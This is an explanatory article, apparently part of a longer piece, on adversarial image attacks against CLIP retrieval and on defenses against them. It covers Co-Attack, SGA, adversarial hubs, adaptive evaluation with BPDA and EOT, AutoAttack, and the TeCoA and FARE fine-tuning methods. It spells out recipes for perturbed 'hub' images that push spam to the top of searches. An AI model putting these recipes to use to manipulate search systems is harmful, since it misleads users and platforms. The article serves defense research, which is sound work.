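# Defending CLIP image-text retrieval against adversarial images: robust encoders, purification and detection

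## How does CLIP match images to text, and what can a perturbed image do?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI published in 2021. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, of the same length. Training brings the vector of a picture close to the vector of a sentence that describes it. A search system can therefore compare a picture with a sentence directly, without tags or file names. Photo collections, shop catalogues and archives of social media posts can use this kind of search.

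An attacker can move an image's CLIP vector a long way by changing its pixels by amounts that people hardly notice. The captions that fit the image then drop out of the results, or the image turns up in unrelated searches. Researchers have tried to prevent this by retraining the image network on attacked images, cleaning images before or during encoding, and detecting attacked images. How well these defenses work depends on how CLIP ranks results and which image the attacker controls.

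### From a picture and a sentence to a ranking

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The text encoder is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They tried two designs for the image encoder: a ResNet, which is a convolutional network (CNN), and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. A learned matrix maps each encoder's output to a vector in a shared space, and scaling that vector to length 1 gives the *embedding* of the image or text.

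Write f(x) for the embedding of image x and g(t) for the embedding of text t. Because both have length 1, their cosine similarity is just the dot product:

$$s(x,t) = f(x)\cdot g(t)$$

It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

During training, CLIP receives a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original runs) and computes all N × N similarities. The loss treats this table as two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each image, which of the N texts belongs to it? For each text, which of the N images? In symbols:

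$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(x_i,t_j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(x_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here τ is a learned "temperature" that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss only requires a caption to be closer to its own image than to the other 32,767 in the batch, so a matching pair doesn't need a high absolute similarity. The strongest retrieval attack exploits this weakness.

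*Image-text retrieval* uses the same similarity after training. The stored collection is the *gallery*, and the text or image a user searches with is the *query*. In text-to-image search, the system encodes the user's sentence, computes its similarity to every image embedding in the gallery, and returns the k most similar images. Image-to-text search uses an image as the query and a collection of texts as the gallery.

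CLIP ranks items only by the similarity between image and text embeddings, so an attacker who controls an item's embedding controls where that item ranks. Some other vision-language models, such as ALBEF and TCL, use embeddings only to draw up a shortlist, then rerank it with a third network that processes the image and text of each pair together.

CLIP can also classify images without training for the task, known as *zero-shot* classification. It embeds each class name as a short text and gives the image the label whose text embedding is closest. This is a small image-to-text search over a fixed gallery of class names. Much of the evidence on defending CLIP comes from zero-shot classification and applies only partly to retrieval, because class names usually lie further apart in the embedding space than thousands of captions of everyday scenes do, and classification never involves searching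 a gallery of images with a text query.

### How researchers score retrieval

The standard measure is *Recall@k* (R@k), how often a correct item is among the first k results. In text-to-image search, each test caption belongs to one image, so R@1 is the percentage of captions for which that image ranks first. In image-to-text search, each image has several correct captions, and a search usually counts as a success if any of them is among the first k results. *Median rank* is the median position of the first correct item across all queries, and its best possible value is 1.

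Nearly every study uses two collections of captioned photographs, MS COCO and Flickr30K. MS COCO has 123,287 images with about five captions each, and its usual test set has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions. Flickr30K has 31,783 images with five captions each, and its test set has 1,000 of those images.

CLIP often fails to rank the right image first even when nobody attacks it. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports text-to-image search results on the COCO test set for OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP. With a ViT image encoder, the right image came first for 48.5% of captions and in the top ten for 81.1%, with a median rank of 2. With the smaller ResNet-50, the figures were 28.3% and 64.1%, with a median rank of 5. Picking at random from the 5,000 images would put the right one first 0.02% of the time. A defense that lowers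 these clean recall figures makes search worse even when there is no attack.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

An attacker who wants the image to look the same has to limit the change. The usual limit is the *perturbation radius*, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so researchers write the radius as a fraction of 255. At a radius of 2/255, a pixel with the value 120 may end up anywhere from 118 to 122, and at 16/255, anywhere from 104 to 136.

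Within that limit the attacker looks for the change that does the most good, from the attacker's point of view. Let J(x) be a score that is high when the attack succeeds. The standard search method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which starts from the original image x and repeats one step:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\epsilon,\;x+\epsilon]}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(x^{(k)})\big)\Big)$$

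The gradient ∇J gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the score. The attacker moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction. The clip operation then brings any value outside the permitted band around the original back into it, and a second clip keeps values between 0 and 255. With the common settings of a 2/255 radius, a 0.5/255 step and ten steps, a pixel value could move by 5/255 without the first clip, which is more than the radius allows.

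Changes of two levels in 255 can matter because there are so many of them. A CLIP image of 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels has 150,528 values. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to these values, moving each one by ε in whichever direction helps the attack changes the score by roughly ε times the sum of all the |g_j|. Each contribution is tiny, but they all have the same sign, whereas the contributions of random noise of the same size mostly cancel.

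PGD is a *white-box attack* because it needs the encoder's weights to compute the gradient. This access is realistic for many search systems, since they run on public CLIP weights.

The choice of J determines the attack's goal, and retrieval allows more choices than classification does. In classification, J is normally the loss on the true label. *FPT-Noise* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP classifiers, describes an attacker who maximizes that loss within the allowed radius.

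### Where the perturbed image sits, and what it is for

An attacker can perturb the query image or an image in the gallery, either to spoil a correct result or to promote an irrelevant item.

| | Spoil a result | Promote an item |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed query image, image-to-text search | The right captions fall out of the first k | A caption of the attacker's choice comes first |
| Perturbed gallery image, text-to-image search | The image stops turning up for its own captions | The image turns up for captions that do not describe it |

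A perturbed query image affects only the searches that use it, whereas a perturbed gallery image is a possible result in every user's searches. To add one to the gallery, an attacker only needs permission to upload images, which shops, forums and social networks give to almost anyone.

Promoting an item is also harder than spoiling a result. An attacker can spoil a result by pushing an embedding away from its original position in whatever direction is easiest. To promote an item, the attacker has to bring its embedding closer to particular texts than those of all the competing images. A zero-shot classification test with attacked images corresponds to the upper left cell of the table, with class names in place of captions, so it is weak evidence about the lower right cell.

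### Co-Attack and SGA: spoiling the match

The first widely used retrieval attacks on CLIP aimed to make correct matches fail. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) introduced Co-Attack, which changes image and caption together. It first replaces one word of the caption, because words are discrete and hard to optimize. It then runs ten PGD steps on the image at radius 2/255, pushing the image embedding away from its original position and from the altered caption. On Flickr30K image-to-text search with a ViT-B/16 encoder (a mid-sized Vision Transformer), the paper reported an attack success rate of 73.8% at R@1, against 64.0% for perturbing image and caption independently and 56.2% for perturbing only the image.

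Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed *Set-level Guidance Attack* (SGA) to also work on models whose weights the attacker does not have. They found that in about half of Co-Attack's failures on other models, the image had moved away from the caption used in the attack but still matched another of its captions. SGA therefore pushes the image away from about five of its captions at once, and does so for copies of the image at five different sizes. In white-box attacks on CLIP ViT-B/16 at the same 2/255 radius on Flickr30K, SGA's success rate at R@1 was 99.08% for image-to-text search and 98.94% for text-to-image search.

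The two papers' figures are not directly comparable. Lu and colleagues reran Co-Attack and got 93.25%, while the original paper reports 73.8%. The step sizes differ, and the two groups probably also count success differently. In the 2022 results for COCO text-to-image search, Co-Attack's success rate doubles from 32.31% at R@1 to 64.67% at R@10. This would make sense if the figures are drops in recall, since recall at R@1 has little room to fall.

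Because both attacks also alter the text, their reported success rates overstate what a perturbed image does alone. Lu and colleagues also report results for the image half of Co-Attack separately. Against the model it was made for, it succeeded in 87.73% of image-to-text searches and 91.72% of text-to-image searches. When they used the same images against a CLIP model with a ResNet-101 encoder, success fell to 7.66% and 9.37%. The joint attack succeeded in 32.52% and 41.82% of searches on that model, but changing only one word of the caption did nearly as well. At this small radius, an image perturbed to spoil a match usually works against the encoder it was made for but rarely against one with a different architecture.

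Later attacks perturb only the images. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports success rates of 99.43% on COCO and 98.87% on Flickr30K for text-to-image search at R@1. That experiment perturbs every image in the gallery, which few real attackers could do. Co-Attack remains a common baseline. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), for example, compares against it at the larger radius of 8/255.

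### One image at the top of thousands of searches

An attacker who wants to promote something needs only one image. In high-dimensional spaces, some points lie unusually close to many others for reasons unrelated to meaning. Information retrieval researchers call these points hubs and have long considered them a nuisance because they put the same irrelevant item into many result lists. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could make one on purpose. They call the result an *adversarial hub*, a perturbed gallery item that ranks high for many unrelated queries.

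The recipe is short. The attacker picks any image, say an advertisement, and collects a small sample of the queries that users are likely to type. In the main experiment this was 100 random captions out of the 25,000 in the COCO test set. The attacker encodes them, scales them to length 1 and takes their mean:

$$c = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} g(q_i)$$

PGD then changes the image to maximize the cosine similarity between its embedding and c, here with 1,000 steps and a radius of 16/255. The attacker does not need to know what else is in the gallery. Zhang and colleagues made 100 hubs this way for each encoder, each from a randomly chosen ordinary image. They added the hubs to the gallery one at a time and ran all 25,000 captions as queries, with no defense in place.

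Besides the two OpenCLIP models, the tests included ImageBind, which extends CLIP's shared space to six kinds of input, and AudioCLIP, which adds sound. All figures are percentages of captions, averaged over the 100 hubs.

| Encoder | Right image first, clean gallery | Right image first, one hub added | Hub first | Hub among first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 48.5 | 11.3 | 84.4 | 98.9 |
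| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 28.3 | 1.4 | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| ImageBind | 48.4 | 10.9 | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8 | 8.8 | 62.0 | 87.5 |

With ImageBind, the adversarial hub was the top result for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub in the same gallery, an ordinary photograph whose embedding was in a crowded region, was the top result for 102.

One hub takes one place in each list of results, so everything below it moves down by one. With the OpenCLIP ViT, R@10 fell only from 81.1% to 79.9%, even though R@1 collapsed. A user who looks through ten results will still mostly find the right image, below the advertisement. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily upload several hubs, and ten of them could presumably fill the first page.

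#### Why the hub outranks the right image

The reason for aiming at the mean is a line of algebra. Take an image embedding v of length 1 and n query embeddings q_1 to q_n, also of length 1, with mean c. The average similarity of the image to the queries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\cdot q_i = v\cdot c = \lVert c\rVert\cos(v,c)$$

The length of c does not depend on the image, so an attacker who raises the image's cosine with c raises its average similarity to all the queries by the same factor. The attacker can therefore optimize toward a single target instead of possibly thousands. The formula also shows that the average similarity can be at most ‖c‖, which it reaches when the image embedding points exactly along c.

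In Zhang and colleagues' measurements of ImageBind on COCO, the center of all the caption embeddings has an average similarity of 0.454 to the individual captions, which is the highest average any image could reach. The perturbed image, or hub, reached 0.392, about 86% of that maximum. An ordinary image has an average similarity of 0.311 to its own captions, 0.081 lower than the hub's average across all captions, so a system that sorts by similarity puts the hub first.

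A matching pair scores as low as 0.311 because of the way CLIP-like encoders arrange their space. Two random captions have an average similarity of 0.219 and two random images 0.292, but a random image and a random caption only 0.014. Texts sit together in one region and images in another. The training loss tolerates this gap, since 0.311 is plenty when the wrong images are at 0.014. It leaves an unoccupied zone much nearer to the captions than any natural image gets, and the attacker moves one image into it. (In image-to-image search the query sits among the gallery images, so the attacker has no such gap to exploit and the hub has a harder time.)

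How tightly the captions cluster matters as much as the gap. For a set of vectors of length 1, the squared length of their mean equals their average similarity to one another, including each vector's similarity to itself. An average similarity of 0.219 therefore implies a mean of length 0.468, close to the measured 0.454. If captions pointed evenly in all directions, their mean would be near zero and no image could be close to most of them.

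These are averages, but images are ranked separately for each caption. To come first, the hub has to outscore all 5,000 images in the COCO test set, and the best of those is often a wrong image. An average margin of 0.081 was enough for the hub to come first for about 85% of captions. The test set is small compared with the gallery of a working search engine. Among several million images, the best ordinary match would tend to score higher, so a hub would probably come first less often.

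#### How much perturbation it takes

A radius of 16/255 is large, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageBind experiment at other radii. At 8/255 the hub still came first for 62.8% of captions and in the top ten for 96.4%, but hub quality varied more, with a standard deviation at R@1 of 10.7 points, compared with 3.1 at 16/255. Raising the radius above 16/255 helps the attacker little. The hub came first for 90.5% of captions at 32/255 and 91.5% at 64/255. By then it is near the ceiling set by the mean, and a larger change mostly makes the tampering easier to see.

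The smallest of these radii is four times the 2/255 used by Co-Attack and SGA. Attacks that spoil a match at 2/255 are well documented, but they don't establish how effective a hub is at that radius. The drop from 85.1% to 62.8% suggests that the hub attack weakens as the budget shrinks. Success at 2/255 doesn't show that a defense can stop a hub at 16/255.

A small sample of queries is enough, since success levels off at around 100 captions, or 0.4% of the test set. The method used to find the middle hardly matters either. The geometric median, another way of finding the center of a cloud of points, gave 85.3%. But aiming at the medoid, the real caption nearest the middle, gave only 11.8%, because even that caption describes something specific.

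#### Attackers who know less

All of this assumes that the attacker has the encoder's weights and a sample of real queries. Zhang and colleagues relaxed both assumptions.

To simulate an attacker without the target's weights, they built hubs against three of the four encoders jointly and tried them on the fourth. The hubs came first for 76.2% of captions on the OpenCLIP ViT and 76.9% on ImageBind, but for only 0.1% on the OpenCLIP ResNet-50 and 0.2% on AudioCLIP. ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of the OpenCLIP ViT, so when either of these two was the target, the attacker had trained against a close relative and the target was unseen only in a formal sense. On the two unrelated encoders, the hubs ranked better than chance (a median of 764 on the ResNet-50 and 597 on AudioCLIP, where chance would give 2,500), but they reached the first ten results for only 0.7% and 1.1% of captions,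 respectively.

Instead of using a substitute model, an attacker can query the target's embedding service directly, trying random changes and keeping those that help. With 100,000 such queries per hub, the hub ranked first for 0.7% of captions on the OpenCLIP ViT and 5.0% on the ResNet-50, where it ranked in the top ten for 23.4%. This attack is slow and much weaker, but it worked to some degree on every encoder in the study.

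So keeping the weights secret helps if the encoder is unlike the public ones, but probably helps little if it is a public CLIP model or a lightly modified version of one. Zhang and colleagues argue that public or lightly modified encoders are the common case, since most deployed systems use one of a small number of encoders.

The attack needs only 100 queries, but it is weaker when the attacker doesn't know what users search for. Hubs built from the captions of MSR-VTT, a video collection, ranked first for 35.8% of COCO captions and in the top ten for 76.8%. Hubs built from descriptions of sounds ranked first for 10.6%, and those built from a collection devoted to bird species for 4.8%. The mean therefore has to be taken over sentences roughly similar to the users' queries.

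#### Hubs for one topic

An attacker who sells cars gains nothing when a hub also appears under "bowl of soup", and an image that tops every search is bound to attract attention. The attacker can use the same method to target one topic by averaging only the queries on that topic. Zhang and colleagues tried this in two ways on ImageBind.

In the first experiment, they averaged all captions that contain a chosen word. The resulting hub ranked first for 28.6% of those captions and in the top ten for 61.7%, but in the top ten for only 0.7% of all captions. In the second, they sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and targeted the center of one cluster. That hub ranked first for every caption in its cluster, and in the top ten for 18.4% of unrelated captions.

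The perfect score is partly due to the setup, since the attacker built the hub by averaging the same captions used to test it. In a fairer test, the hub was built from MSR-VTT captions and tested on COCO captions, within clusters that mixed the two, and it still came first 91.1% of the time. Sentences on one topic lie closer together than sentences in general, so their mean is longer. This raises the ceiling on the hub's average similarity to them and gives the attacker more room to beat the right image. Topic hubs beat the right images more reliably than general hubs but turn up in far fewer searches, so they are harder to find by looking for images that turn up everywhere.

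## How is a defense tested against an attacker who knows it?

Suppose a photo site cleans every uploaded image before encoding it. Write D(x) for the cleaned version of image x, and let J be the attacker's score, computed on whatever image reaches the encoder. An attacker who knows nothing of the cleaning looks for the change δ that maximizes J(x + δ). An attacker who knows about it has a different problem to solve:

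$$\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} J\big(D(x+\delta)\big)$$

An *adaptive attack* is designed with full knowledge of the defense. Many cleaning steps will spoil a perturbation made for the encoder alone, because such a perturbation depends on fine details of that encoder. Spoiling it is therefore weak evidence that a cleaning step will also stop a perturbation fitted to the cleaning step and the encoder together.

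A defense's accuracy can fall sharply when the attack takes the defense into account. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) re-tested nine defenses that run extra optimization on each image before classifying it. One of them corrects the network's activations as the image passes through. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it raised accuracy from 0% to 34.5% against images made with 20 PGD steps for the undefended classifier at a radius of 2/255. When the same 20 steps used an approximate gradient of the defended classifier, accuracy fell to 9.5%. A stronger version of PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

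All nine original papers overstated their results, and four of the defenses made the underlying classifier easier to attack. Anti-adversary, which researchers still use as a comparison for CLIP defenses, had a reported accuracy of 79.2% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6%, the same as the classifier scored without the defense.

Papers on cleaning images for CLIP at test time mostly report the easier test, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defense. *FPT-Noise* and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) both give the attacker only CLIP's weights and gradients. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard white-box setting and argues that it is realistic, since anyone can download CLIP but outsiders don't know how a site processes its images. That is fair for an attacker who tries once, but one who can keep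 uploading images and checking where they rank will soon notice that something is wrong, and can then guess at the defense. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* includes an appendix with the objective for an adaptive attack (one designed around the defense), and concedes that such attacks can get around test-time defenses.

### What the attacker has to work with

"White-box" can therefore mean two different things. In order of how much the attacker needs, from most to least, the usual attacks are:

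- A white-box attack on the defended system. The attacker has the weights of every network involved and the code of the defense. If the defense is random, the attacker knows how it draws its random numbers but not which ones it will draw.
- A white-box attack on the encoder alone, the setting of the CLIP papers above.
- A query-based attack. The attacker has no weights but can send the system many images and use its answers. Some of these attacks need similarity or class scores, and others need only the final decision.
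- A transfer attack. The attacker makes the image on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the target.

An attack on the encoder alone is a transfer attack that uses the undefended encoder as the substitute. A query-based attacker doesn't need to know about the defense, because the system's answers already include its effect. The attacks are ordered by what they assume about the attacker, not by how dangerous they are. In the hub experiments on undefended encoders, images made on an encoder closely related to the target did far better than images made with 100,000 queries to the target itself.

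Testers usually assume that the attacker knows as much as possible about the defense. Zhang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A successful attack shows that a defense is weak, but a defense may survive only because the attack was poor. The robust accuracy measured in a test is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack can lower.

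### When the gradient leads nowhere

PGD can miss a harmful perturbation within the radius when the defense leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, a problem known as *gradient masking*. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found gradient masking in seven of the nine defenses they examined from a single conference, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. They traced the masking to steps with no usable gradient, randomness, and long chains of computation in which gradients shrink toward zero or grow too large.

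Rounding is the simplest example of a defense step that gives the attacker no useful gradient. If a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, then 119 becomes 112 and 121 becomes 128, so an attacker's change of two levels can become a change of 16 levels at the encoder. But the slope of a rounding function is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so PGD computes a gradient of zero and never moves from its starting point. The defense then looks perfect in the test, even though small changes can still affect the encoder.

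The answer is *backward-pass approximation* (the literature calls it BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defense, computes the encoder's gradient at the result, and then pretends that the defense had left the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x J(D(x)) \approx \nabla_z J(z)\Big|_{z=D(x)}$$

An attacker can ignore the cleaning step when computing gradients because the step is supposed to return nearly the same image. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues used this method against JPEG compression, reduced color depth and similar transformations, accounting for randomness where necessary. The best of these transformations had kept ImageNet classification accuracy above 60% under earlier attacks, but this attack reduced it to 0%.

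Computing the gradient as if the defense left the image unchanged is less accurate when the defense changes the image in many small steps. For one such purifier, Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at the intermediate images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 51.0% to 3.7%. Re-evaluations of diffusion purification have had the same difficulty. Even an exact gradient through the defense may mislead the attacker. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of image compression as a defense for classifiers, found that a compression model named Hyperprior did well against attacks using exact gradients but failed against attacks using substituted ones.

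### Averaging over a random defense

Many defenses randomly crop the image, resize it or add noise to it. The attacker can get a gradient, but it is for one random draw of these changes, and the system will make a different draw when it processes the uploaded image.

Suppose a defense shifts the image one pixel left or right with equal probability. Raising a certain pixel value by one level changes the attacker's score by +5 after a left shift and by −2 after a right shift. The average change is +1.5, so the attacker should raise the value.

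An attacker who computes a single gradient per step gets +5 half the time and −2 the other half. PGD uses only the sign, so it moves the value up in half of its steps and down in the other half, with no net change. Accuracy stays high, and a careless tester would conclude that the defense is robust.

If the attacker instead averages ten draws per step, the average is positive whenever at least three of the ten shifts are to the left, which has a probability of 968/1,024, or about 95%. The value therefore goes up in nearly every step. Raising it by two levels still adds 3 to the average score, so the defense only made the right direction harder to find.

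This is *expectation over transformation* (EOT). If t is a random transformation, the attacker maximizes the average score and estimates its gradient from n draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[J(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x J(t_i(x))$$

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks a randomized defense by averaging gradients over several random draws at each step. Using ten draws per step, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that randomly switches off neurons to 0% at a radius of about 8/255. They also used EOT against a defense that randomly resizes and pads images, whose paper had called an attack over all the possible random patterns computationally impossible. Its accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten of ten trials. Ten draws are not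 always enough. Croce and colleagues used 200 against a purifier that first adds noise, and cut its accuracy from a reported 69.7% to 33.7%.

### Signs that the gradient is masked

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a reader suspicious, because a working gradient attack would not produce them:

- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- A query-based or transfer attack beats the white-box attack.
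- Random guessing within the radius finds harmful perturbations that PGD misses.
- A larger radius doesn't help the attacker, or accuracy stays above zero when there is no limit on the change at all.

Papers on defenses now often report such checks. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a random classifier for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.8% under a query-based attack and 76.6% under a gradient-based suite. Masked gradients would tend to make the gradient-based attacks the weaker ones. Accuracy also kept falling as PGD took more steps, up to 100. However, the PGD runs averaged only five draws per step, so an attacker who averaged more might lower accuracy further.

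*DRIFT* (2025) checks the gradient directly. It moves an image a tiny distance in a random direction, measures how much the loss changes, and compares this with the change that the gradient predicts. It uses the same random draws on both sides of the comparison, since otherwise noise would obscure the result. The two changes nearly agreed for its own defense of an ImageNet classifier. Agreement shows that the gradient is accurate near the image. The gradient can still lead PGD to a poor local maximum further away, so this check complements a strong attack but can't replace one.

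Passing all of these tests does not prove that a defense is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses, almost all of which came with an adaptive evaluation. The original testers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defenses with existing techniques, using simpler attacks and better-chosen losses, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

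### What an AutoAttack score means

AutoAttack is the closest thing to an automatic test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) built it from four attacks on classifiers. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, starting with large steps. When progress stalls, they halve the step size and return to the best image found so far. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

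One version of PGD uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the overall size of the classifier's scores. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient when a classifier is nearly certain of its answer, so a classifier can seem robust just because its scores are large. The other loss cancels the overall size by dividing the gap between the top scores by another gap between scores. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under attack was 79.7% with cross-entropy and 41.2% with the other loss.

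Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random parts. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one classifier, and more than 10 points lower for 13. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

For a CLIP encoder with retrained weights and no extra processing steps, an AutoAttack score is a good upper limit on zero-shot classification accuracy under attack at the stated radius. The score is much less informative for defenses that process each image at test time. AutoAttack has a version for randomized classifiers, which averages 20 gradients, but it doesn't substitute gradients where a defense has none.

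Using AutoAttack as a transfer attack is worse, because by default it returns the original image when it fails and stops pushing an image further once the label has changed. Croce and colleagues show the effect on a CIFAR-10 defense built on a robust classifier. The classifier alone had an accuracy of 53.9%. When they generated AutoAttack images on it and passed them to the defended version, accuracy appeared to rise to 60.9%. With PGD images pushed as far as possible, accuracy was 52.2%, no better than without the defense.

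### Aiming at rank

An attack on zero-shot classification needs only one wrong class name to overtake the right one. A hub has to overtake the best of thousands of images, and do so again for each of thousands of queries. For a single query q, it reaches the first k results if

$$s(x',q) > m_k(q)$$

where x′ is the perturbed image and m_k(q) is the k-th highest similarity among the other images in the gallery. The attacker wants this to hold for as many queries as possible. But a count of queries has the same flaw as rounding: it is flat almost everywhere, so PGD needs a smooth substitute.

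Tramèr and colleagues ask that a substitute loss be *consistent*, meaning that a better value always goes with a more successful attack. The hub attack's loss, similarity to the mean of the queries, doesn't quite meet that standard. Suppose that the best competing image has a similarity of 0.35 to each of three queries. A hub with similarities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10 ranks first for two queries, while one with 0.30 for all three ranks first for none, yet both average 0.30. The mean works very well on undefended encoders. If a defense stops the attack that uses it, the tester should also try a loss closer to the real goal, such as a smoothed count of the queries won. That loss requires a sample of the gallery, or of similar images, to estimate m_k(q).

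Randomized defenses also work differently in retrieval, where a search system normally encodes a gallery image once, at upload. If the defense makes a random draw at that point, every later search uses the resulting embedding. An attacker can upload the same hub ten times and needs only one copy to get past the defense, so a test that counts the attack as successful only if all ten copies work would overstate the defense's strength.

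Adaptive tests on retrieval are rare. Zhang and colleagues briefly tried one, including common image transformations such as JPEG compression, blur and random flips when they optimized their hubs. In text-to-image search on COCO with ImageBind, these hubs still came first for 24.6% of captions, compared with 85.1% without a defense. Even 24.6% is a lot for one image. Zhang and colleagues left stronger attacks to future work.

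### A checklist for robust accuracy figures

A defense should be tested at more than one attack *radius*, chosen to suit the threat. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) found in *ReACT-CLIP* that CLIP's test-time defenses are usually tuned to a narrow range of radii and degrade sharply against stronger attacks. The counterattacks in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* gave an average accuracy of 39.2% on 16 classification datasets at a radius of 1/255 and 20.6% at 4/255. The defense ran five correction steps instead of two at the larger radius, an adjustment a real site could not make without knowing the attacker's radius.

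The attack should run for enough *steps* that adding more no longer lowers accuracy. Ten steps are common in work on CLIP, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. The *loss* should match the attacker's goal. *Access* means whether the attacker optimized through the defense or only through the encoder. If the defense is random, each step should use enough *random draws* that adding more changes nothing.

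The table applies these points to the hub attack and to the main test of CLIP's counterattacks.

| | Hub attack, Zhang and colleagues (retrieval) | *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (classification) |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 16/255, with further tests from 8/255 to 64/255 | 1/255 and 4/255 |
| Steps | 1,000 | 10 |
| Loss | Similarity to the mean of 100 captions | Loss on the true class |
| Access | Encoder weights, no defense in place | Encoder weights, defense unknown to the attacker |
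| Random draws | Not needed | None, because the attacker never runs the defense |

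## How do TeCoA and FARE make the image encoder robust?

*Adversarial fine-tuning* continues the training of a pretrained encoder on attacked images. It adds no processing step at test time, so researchers can test the retrained encoder directly with PGD and AutoAttack. Mao, Geng and colleagues proposed the first such method for CLIP, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues followed with FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) in *Robust CLIP* (2024). Both methods change only the image encoder, so a site that adopts one can keep its text encoder and any stored text embeddings but has to encode its gallery images again.

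### An attack inside every training step

Ordinary training looks for encoder weights θ that make a loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta)$$

In the inner maximization, PGD attacks the encoder by holding its weights fixed and searching within the radius for the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is a normal training step that holds the perturbed images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. PGD then attacks the next batch using the new weights. Training needs new perturbations each time because an encoder trained on a fixed set of perturbed images could learn to handle those and remain vulnerable to others.

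PGD makes training slow. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the encoder, about as much work as an ordinary training step, so an update with ten-step PGD takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum of the loss. With too few steps, the encoder trains against a weaker attack than the radius allows.

### TeCoA: matching attacked images to class names

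TeCoA uses the labels of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. As in zero-shot classification, each class name becomes the embedding of a short text, such as "a photo of a golden retriever". For an attacked image z of class y, the loss is the cross-entropy over the 1,000 texts:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z,y) = -\log\frac{e^{s(z,t_y)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{s(z,t_k)/\tau}}$$

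This is the image-to-text half of CLIP's original training loss, with class names in place of captions. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 to the right name and 0.20 to its only serious rival. At τ = 0.01, the lowest temperature OpenAI allowed when it trained CLIP, the right name is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the rival, and the loss is 0.007. An attack that swaps the two similarities raises the loss to 5.0. PGD searches for image changes that raise the loss in this way, and the weight update then reduces their effect.

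The class names help robustness carry over to classes outside ImageNet because CLIP's text encoder places related names near one another, whereas an ordinary classifier treats its classes as unrelated numbers. An encoder that keeps attacked images of dogs close to the names of dog breeds will probably keep them close to "puppy" too, even if "puppy" was not a training class. Mao and colleagues also tried training a visual prompt, a small set of added inputs, instead of the encoder's weights. Fine-tuning the weights worked better than the prompt, except when the loss used no text.

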